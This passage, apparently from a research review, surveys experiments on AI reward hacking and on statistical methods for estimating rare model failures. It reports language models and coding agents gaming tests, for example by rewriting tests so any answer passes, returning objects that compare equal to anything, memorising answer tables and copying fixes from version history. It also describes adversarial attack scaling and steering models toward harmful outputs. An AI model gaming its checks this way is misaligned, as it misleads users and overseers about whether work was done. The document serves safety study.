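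It is less clear how growing capability affects vulnerability to attacks that exploit a policy's mistakes, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives arguments in both directions. Capability often improves robustness. Image classifiers, for example, withstand attacks better after pretraining on other data. Many weaknesses also look like incompetence, such as KataGo's trouble with positions that require careful counting. Perhaps such systems only imitate intelligence, and the problem will fade as they acquire the real thing. But KataGo was superhuman and still lost to a weak attacker, and there is evidence that making a system robust reduces its ordinary accuracy. If developers prefer accuracy, the most capable system at any time may be among the more vulnerable ones.

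The 2023 essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem of adversarial attacks before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. It gives a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. Its standard for a solution is low, requiring only that attackers have no practical way to cause a catastrophe. An AI could meet that standard even if attackers could always trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade, or if it temporarily lost control of most of its resources, as long as the harm was not permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of tricks. These are personal estimates, made three years before OpenAI reported its results with GPT-Red.

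It is therefore plausible that good behaviour improves more slowly than an agent's reach grows when the objective is faulty. Whether the same is true of mistakes is undecided, and they may well become rarer overall. Predicting that more capable agents will be less safe requires showing that reach does grow faster. But there is already reason to doubt that a safe agent's successor will also be safe, because nobody has measured both rates.

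## What experiments show about capability and failure

The corridor robot gets worse as its planner improves only because the example was designed that way. To find out whether real agents do the same, researchers have to vary capability and count failures. More capable agents fail more often in some of these experiments and less often in others. The results depend largely on what the researchers counted as capability and as failure. Some researchers nevertheless take it for granted that failures increase with capability. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter".

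### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar in a patient with diabetes, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

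| Environment | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Health given too little weight | Did not fall |
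| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Jerky movement given too little weight | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | Did not fall |
| Blood sugar | Health risk instead of the patient's costs | Fell gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour above a certain network size, and its true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. The corridor robot makes the same kind of switch when its planner reaches 15 steps.

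In one traffic experiment, the agent controlled some of the cars, including cars joining a highway from a side road, and its proxy reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the side road and stay there. Suppose nine cars are driving at 100 km/h and a tenth wants to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 80, the average speed is 80. If it never moves, the average is 90, because nine cars drive at 100 and one at 0. Staying put therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the people in the tenth car never reach their destination.

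In the Riverraid case with the shooting penalty, extra capability did no harm. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, and checkpoints earn points in the real game. The proxy was wrong, but the skill it rewarded was also useful for the true goal. (Some agents did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting.)

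Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways:

- They trained a Riverraid agent for longer, with the proxy that gives jerky movement too little weight. The true reward rose at first and then fell, although larger networks had done no harm with this proxy.
- They let a traffic agent control acceleration more finely. Its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell.
- They gave an epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population. The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

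The Riverraid result means that a faulty reward can look safe when researchers vary one kind of capability and unsafe when they vary another.

Checking only the correlation between proxy and true reward would have missed most of these faults, because the correlation was positive in most cases, even for fully trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Each detector did poorly in at least one of five cases, rating a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%.

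The experiment shows that greater capability can lower the true reward with nothing else changed, and that the drop can be sudden. The five-out-of-nine result does not estimate how often real rewards fail, because the researchers chose the faults. In the blood sugar case, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the researchers took the patient's expenses as the true reward.

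### Language models trained on faulty tests

This experiment is easy to repeat with language models on programming problems, because a developer can train on a faulty set of tests and measure performance with a better set. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, using a test program with three known loopholes. For example, a model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the faulty tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

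After the same amount of training, Qwen2.5 models hacked 8% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion, and 65% with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but three sizes are too few to show whether the rate jumps or climbs steadily, and the smallest model might have caught up with longer training.

Training time mattered as much as size. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the complete tests rose to 49% by about step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its score on the faulty tests climbed to 86%. The model had stopped solving problems it could solve earlier. Hacking reached 25% of answers, the researchers' threshold for frequent hacking, at about step 164.

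Beigi and colleagues also measured whether the model understood the loopholes by showing it wrong solutions and asking how they might pass the tests. Its score on these questions rose first, and hacking became frequent about 40 steps later. When the researchers switched a model that was already hacking to the true reward, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model explained the loopholes about as well as before. After they switched back to the faulty reward, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps. So a model can know how to hack but rarely do it, and a low hacking rate is weak evidence of what the model would do under a different reward.

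In this environment, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers ended up with hacking rates between 45% and 50%. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found much more varied rates. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

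When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then took models that had not cheated and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before applying the same reinforcement learning. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these solutions, which it tended to do when it couldn't find an answer. After the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in about 96% of cases. The rate for Llama3.1-8B, a model of nearly the same size trained the same way, stayed close to zero.

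Smaller models seemed more resistant to cheating. Llama3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time, but its rate rose to about 80% when Khalifa and colleagues first trained it on data in which 5% to 20% of the solutions involved cheating. The apparent effect of size was partly due to how many cheating examples the model had seen. In this environment, a model's training is a better predictor of whether it will cheat than its number of parameters.

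### Coding agents and hidden tests

These models learned to exploit a fault during the experiment. Other studies examine how finished coding agents get their scores. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests for each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. The written instructions required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

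Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and here the more capable models did better. Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher MMLU scores passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller. Every model still had a gap, and a strong model's could be large. The coding tool Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 points with each of three methods of searching for a better program.

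Most of this gap comes from unintended failures rather than deliberate cheating. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and passed all the visible tests, but the pieces didn't work together and it passed only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare, so their result mainly shows that more capable agents write better programs. The gap still matters for safety because a user who relies on the visible tests is misled whether or not the agent exploited them deliberately.

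Giving agents more time to search, another form of capability, did not reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero however long the agents searched, and the worst gaps often grew. On a task to build a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, one search first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected for the visible score, so it chose the table.

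Longer tasks were also more dangerous. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. As agents improve, people give them longer tasks, so an agent that does better on every task could still produce larger failures in use. However, program length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

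### From 2% to 68% to zero

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) compared successive commercial models on existing benchmarks that contained accidental loopholes. In one of these benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to repair a fault in real software. For some tasks, the project's version history still contained the official repair, so an agent could look it up and copy it.

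The researchers collected passing attempts and used language models to judge whether the agent had knowingly exploited a loophole. They counted a task as a violation if the agent did so in any passing attempt.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% of 49 tasks | Fable 5: 73% of 49 | Fable 5.1: 11% of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% of 104 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% of 104 | GPT-6 Astra: 0% of 96 |

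GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without a violation, while GPT-5.1 exploited only one task that GPT-5.6 Sol passed without a violation. The loopholes were already there when GPT-5.1 attempted the tasks, so the increase is the clearest evidence that greater capability leads agents to exploit existing faults.

The subsequent drop is harder to interpret because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which is then no longer counted. Fable 5.1, for example, did not pass 12 of the tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's rate was still 67%, so the drop is real. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have passed, without a confirmed violation, most of the 71 tasks on which Sol had cheated.

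Luo and colleagues used data from past test runs with different settings, and the newest models may have had less access to the version history or the internet. They therefore do not credit the drop to better alignment, and the same problem affects the increase. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain because two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and disagreed on eight, although the automatic judges matched them on all of the other 31.

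On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the pattern for OpenAI's models was similar but much weaker. The rate rose from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1's rate was slightly higher than Fable 5's, at 3% compared with 1.5%.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty programming tasks, three times each. It reports that attempts to cheat were most common on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve, and that the two tasks without any attempts were among those with the most consistent scores. It also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones.

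*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine learning tasks with an optional shortcut. Overall, 57% of judgements were that the submitted solution had used the shortcut, but the rate ranged from 16% to 82.5% across task types. The rate was lower on larger datasets, probably because more data made the tasks easier to solve without the shortcut. Telling agents to use valid methods reduced the rate by only 6 percentage points.

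### Larger models under attack

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models better withstand an opponent who searches for inputs on which they fail, which none of these earlier studies had. The researchers used two families of language models, ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text, then repeatedly replaces them, using the model's own weights to work out which replacements would push the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers included only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, to avoid counting ordinary errors as successful attacks.

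Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. All of these models did well on ordinary spam emails, so their accuracy on those emails did not show how much they differed under attack.

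Howe and colleagues used adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. Five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they learned more from each example. But each round took more computation, and the larger models needed more computation in total.

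The larger models also performed better when the attacker moved the added text slightly before the end. When the attacker put it at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

To see who gains when both sides get more computing power, let D be the computation the defender spends on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the results roughly follow

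A ∝ D^s,

where s is below 1 for every model size tested. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would multiply A by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their computation would then have more than they needed, and would succeed more than 2% of the time. So the attacker gains if both sides double their spending and the model stays the same size.

Larger models shift this relationship in the defender's favour, because they take more effort to attack for the same defensive effort. If the trend continues, Howe and colleagues expect that attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more effort than defending it. They are extrapolating from models that are small by current standards, and the defenders used only one method. Developers can combine several, and OpenAI's results with GPT-Red suggest that extensive adversarial training improves robustness at much larger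 scales. However, KataGo remained vulnerable to ring attacks despite its superhuman skill and repeated retraining.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the loophole is to find. Suppose an agent first tries to solve a task honestly and succeeds with probability s. If it fails, it looks for a loophole, finds one with probability e, and uses it with probability w. Its hacking rate is then

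h = (1 − s) · e · w.

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the agent always uses a loophole it finds, so w is 1.

| Agent | Solves the task honestly | Finds a hard loophole | Hacking rate, hard loophole | Hacking rate, obvious loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Middling | 30% | 80% | 56% | 70% |
| Strong | 90% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the loophole is obvious, e is 1 for every agent and the rate falls as agents improve. SpecBench is close to this case, because nearly every model could satisfy the visible tests and the models differed mainly in whether they could build the whole program. If the loophole is hard to find, the rate rises as agents become able to find it, then falls as they stop needing it. This would fit the finding that cheating is most common at the edge of a model's ability. It would also fit the rise and fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but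 that rate could also have fallen because a developer trained the newest models not to cheat, which lowers w, or because the version history was out of reach, which lowers e. The published rates aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The formula fails when training rewards the loophole directly. Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model stopped producing honest solutions that it had been able to find, because the faulty tests rewarded hacks at least as much. An agent like this doesn't become safer by getting better at the task. The same is true of the merging cars, because merging never scores higher than staying put, however well they drive.

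Researchers also measure different things. A hacking rate can go up while the number of unsolved tasks goes down. In the table, the weak agent hacks least when the loophole is hard to find, but it is by far the least useful. Zhao and colleagues' average gap shrinks with capability, but their worst gaps don't disappear with more search. Howe and colleagues test only on texts that someone has altered to cause an error. An agent can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

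The measures of capability are just as mixed. They include parameter count, training steps, exam scores, search time and release date, and a model that is ahead on one may be behind on another. A general knowledge exam doesn't test whether a model can find a loophole or will use one. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size, yet one almost never cheated and the other almost always did.

Finally, researchers deliberately added the loopholes in most of these experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such work, accepts that models can game their rewards but considers it uncertain whether they would do so in natural conditions. The SWE-Bench Pro results partly address this uncertainty because the loopholes there were accidental, but the results come from a benchmark rather than ordinary use.

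### Which versions of the claim hold up

More capable agents do not generally fail more often. Pan and colleagues saw no fall in true reward in four cases, stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, and the latest models had low rates on SWE-Bench Pro. Model size alone is a poor predictor of both hacking and robustness against attacks.

There is good support for the narrower claim that a more capable agent can do worse by the true reward, sometimes suddenly, if the reward used in training is faulty and training continues to select for it. This has happened in simulated traffic with small networks and in programming with language models. No one knows how often it happens with the rewards developers use in practice.

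There is also fair evidence that faults can go unused until a model is able to exploit them. It comes from one benchmark with uneven test conditions and a comparison of three model sizes, but both show loopholes that weaker models rarely or never used and stronger ones used often. For an owner about to upgrade, this matters more than the average trend. Someone who tested GPT-5.1 on those 104 tasks would have wrongly expected very little cheating from its successors, while someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol would have wrongly expected a great deal from GPT-6 Astra.

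## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Comparing the failure rates of an agent and its successor requires measuring both, but a test without failures gives only an upper limit on the rate. Suppose a robot makes n independent test trips and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The owner can then be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the robot may still fail as often as once in 1,000 trips. To show with the same confidence that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 300 million miles without a crash.

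Medical researchers use this rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Robot tests need the same caution, because if the testers recognise only half of the failures that occur, the limit doubles to 6/n.

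If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 1,000 |

Three million trials without a failure are just enough to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a million. At that rate, a product used a billion times could still fail 1,000 times.

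Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than finding one failure. With k observed failures, the typical relative error is about 1/√k, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that the four-legged robot Go2 fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would need about 2,800 attempts to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. If the robot failed once in 100,000 attempts, they would need ten million attempts to see 100 failures. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from far fewer trials.

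### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid standing from random starting poses and failed if it fell over. The typical humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 episodes and then failed once in 110,000 episodes. If testers ran another 300,000 random episodes, they would still have a 7% chance of seeing no failures.

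A neural network could learn to predict which poses are dangerous, but it would need many examples of failure. Uesato and colleagues took these examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often. During training, they recorded each starting pose, how far training had progressed and whether the agent fell. They trained a network on these records to estimate the chance of failure from any pose. To test the final agent, they drew a batch of poses from the usual distribution and ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with new batches until the agent fell.

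| Agent | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

These are medians over five agents of each kind. For the humanoid, the average search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The predictor can rank situations by danger without estimating how often the final agent fails. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) · h, where g(x) is the difficulty of situation x and h is the fallibility of the agent. The ranking depends only on g, and an early agent with an h 1,000 times as large provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn it. This works only if the same situations are hard for both agents. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like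 the earlier ones.

A simpler search reruns the starting poses that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, it typically found a failure after about 10,000 episodes. But one agent had learned to handle all of those poses and still fell from others, so rerunning old failures would have made it look safe.

Guided search also helps in choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of its training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the researchers could not rank those 36. The predictor helped them select a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

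### Extrapolating from near misses

A search can find a failure without showing how many more to expect in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by measuring how close a language model comes to failing on each test query. A model that refuses a dangerous request today may comply on one attempt in 1,000. Let p be the probability that its response to a given query shows the bad behaviour. The query's risk score is

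ψ = −log(−log p).

The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

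log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score. The first two rows of this table come from this hypothetical test, and the others extrapolate from them.

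| Number of queries | Highest score expected | Chance that this query gets a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The worst query in the test would get a harmful response about once in 90 attempts, so a tester who tried each query once would probably have seen nothing wrong. The worst of a million queries would get a harmful response more than a third of the time.

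Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated the probability 72% of the time.

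A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of responses to every query would have taken too much compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the average error was only a factor of 1.5. The largest simulated deployments had 500,000 queries, so nobody has checked the forecasts at a billion queries.

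They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send each query once. This chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the repeated-use formula with a different p for each query. It can be high even if no query is particularly dangerous, because many small chances add up.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in tests, then corrects the estimate. Take the robot that always fails at a half-closed fire door, which it meets on one trip in a million. If a tester half closes the door on 50 of 100 test trips, the robot fails 50 times. The half-closed door is 500,000 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimate is 50/500,000 failures in 100 trips, or one failure in a million trips, which is the true rate.

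In general, the tester replaces the ordinary distribution P with another distribution Q and estimates the failure rate as

(1/n) Σ c_i · P(x_i)/Q(x_i),

where x_i is the situation on trip i and c_i is 1 if the robot fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, provided that Q includes every situation in which the robot could fail.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in nearly every round of testing. Suppose that, unknown to the tester, the robot also fails whenever the sprinklers are on, which happens on one trip in 100,000. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But there is only a 0.05% chance that the sprinklers come on during the other 50 test trips, so the tester will almost certainly report one in a million. If they do come on once, that failure has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to 2%. A tester can therefore see many failures and a steady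 estimate and still miss the main danger.

Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose Q. They then needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, rather than the 510,000 needed with random sampling. For the driving agent, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000.

With language models, testers can change the model instead of the situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (April 2026) estimated how often five models give a harmful answer to a given request. To make harmful answers more common, they measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. They weighted each harmful answer in proportion to p/q, where p is the probability that the original model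 would write it and q is the probability that the altered model would. To keep these ratios from becoming extreme, they could blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Such estimates could also provide the risk scores that Jones and colleagues found resource-intensive to measure.

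Angell and colleagues show that testing each request once can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The risk also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording of it. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another.

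In October 2026, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used safety training itself to make failures common. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to write secure code, such as a comparison of two passwords whose running time reveals nothing about them. Let M be the model before some safety training and N the model after it. For each possible next word u, they define a family of models by

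log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α · (log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values push the model further in the direction opposite to the safety training, so insecure code becomes more common.

They measure the failure rate at one value of α where failures are common but not nearly universal. They then use the word probabilities of the failures they sampled to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and extend a straight line back to the safer model. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at α = 4.5. If the logarithm fell by 1.5 for each unit of α (an invented figure), the rate at α = −1 would be lower by a factor of e^(1.5 × 5.5), or about 3,800, giving roughly one failure in 32,000 attempts. A slope of 1.65 would lower the estimate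 by a further factor of 2.3, so the result depends heavily on the slope.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly, which were as low as a few failures in 100,000. They also applied importance sampling to the same samples. It worked well when the insecure code took only one form, but in longer programs failures took several forms, and it could miss the ones that mattered. One estimate was 77 times too low because the altered model hardly ever produced the original model's typical failures. Another was 11 times too high because one rare failure appeared once and dominated the total, as with the sprinklers. The straight-line estimates were closer in both cases, though elsewhere one was eight times too low and another five times too high. These tests involved one model and short pieces of code.

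*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) extends importance sampling to events as rare as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, this was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. These events were things like particular words appearing in the output of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Their true probabilities could be checked independently, which is rarely possible for a real catastrophe.

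All of these methods require access to the model's internal workings or word probabilities. An outside tester can instead split a rare event into a series of more common ones, just as a chance of one in 10,000 is the product of four chances of one in ten. The tester starts with random prompts, keeps the 10% that cause the most severe behaviour, creates variations at least as severe, and repeats. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method, with as few as 200 queries, to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The method requires a severity score that rises gradually, so it would work poorly for a failure that either happens or doesn't, such as a robot falling. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting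 probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Importance sampling produces many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if they are severe. Extrapolation avoids this danger, but it can be badly wrong if the test leaves out a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors with real user prompts. They used Jones and colleagues' method to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply to a toxic prompt with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

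In May 2026, they proposed training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large collection of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that stands for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the larger set, and train the model to reduce this error. A model could also make the forecast more accurate by failing more often. To discourage this, they ignore any part of a training update that would raise a task's risk score. In one experiment without this precaution, forecasts improved, but a model's highest chance of revealing a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

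Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on a reinforcement learning agent that crosses a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about one in 700 had many. A test set of 96 layouts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 1,920 contained about three. They used the agent's expected regret as the risk score, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

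Their training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a higher return, which reduced it by a factor of 15. When they also corrected the forecasts using errors from the training tasks, their training reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training. It also reduced the agent's worst regret to less than a third of its original value, so the more predictable agent was also safer. For a language model guarding a password, their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for direct safety training.

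However, the training collection has to contain the rare kinds of task. Developers who have such a collection could train on it directly to prevent the failures it contains. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful to those who need repeated forecasts from small tests. They tested it only on new tasks of the same kinds, so their results don't show that a model will fail predictably on kinds of task nobody has thought of.

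### Opponents and newly reachable states

Each of these methods assumes that situations in deployment come from the tested range or a known variation on it. Uesato and colleagues search only among the starting conditions used in training. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same distribution but note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

A known variation need not be a problem. If builders will leave fire doors half closed on one trip in ten, an owner who has tested the robot at such doors can recalculate its failure rate as one in ten. *SCARCE* (2026) similarly examines how a language model's failure rate depends on the share of users who are attackers. Suppose ordinary users cause a failure once in ten million messages and attackers cause one in a thousand. If one message in a thousand comes from an attacker, the overall rate is about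 1.1 in a million, and attackers cause 91% of the failures. If the attackers' share of messages grows tenfold, the overall rate rises about ninefold. An owner therefore needs to know who will use a system before relying on such an estimate to decide how widely to release it.

But attackers can also improve. If they find a wording that works half the time, the failure rate rises from one in a thousand to one in two, and the earlier estimate is too low by a factor of 500. This can happen even if the original statistics were sound, as with KataGo's record before the ring attack.

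Small changes in the mix of inputs can also greatly change the worst case. If a new kind of query makes up one in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, but a billion queries in deployment will include it about 10,000 times. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures, yet their highest scores in a large enough deployment can differ by any amount.

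Upgrading an agent can take it outside the tested range even if its environment stays the same. Extreme value forecasts extrapolate to more queries, but only for the same model. For example, a perfect forecast for GPT-5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro would not have predicted how often GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the benchmark's loopholes.

In the corridor with the faulty scanner, a predictor trained on the failures of weaker robots would have no examples to learn from, because none of those robots reaches the scanner from the usual starting point.

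If the owner started a 14-step robot one step closer to the scanner, it would go straight there and reveal the fault. Importance sampling would give this failure a weight of zero because real trips never start from that place, so the estimate for the 14-step robot would correctly remain zero. But the failure would be the most useful test result for an owner about to install a 15-step planner. Testing from states that the current agent cannot reach by itself can expose faults that its successor will reach, but only if the testers think to include those states.

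## Early stopping: limiting how far a reward is optimised

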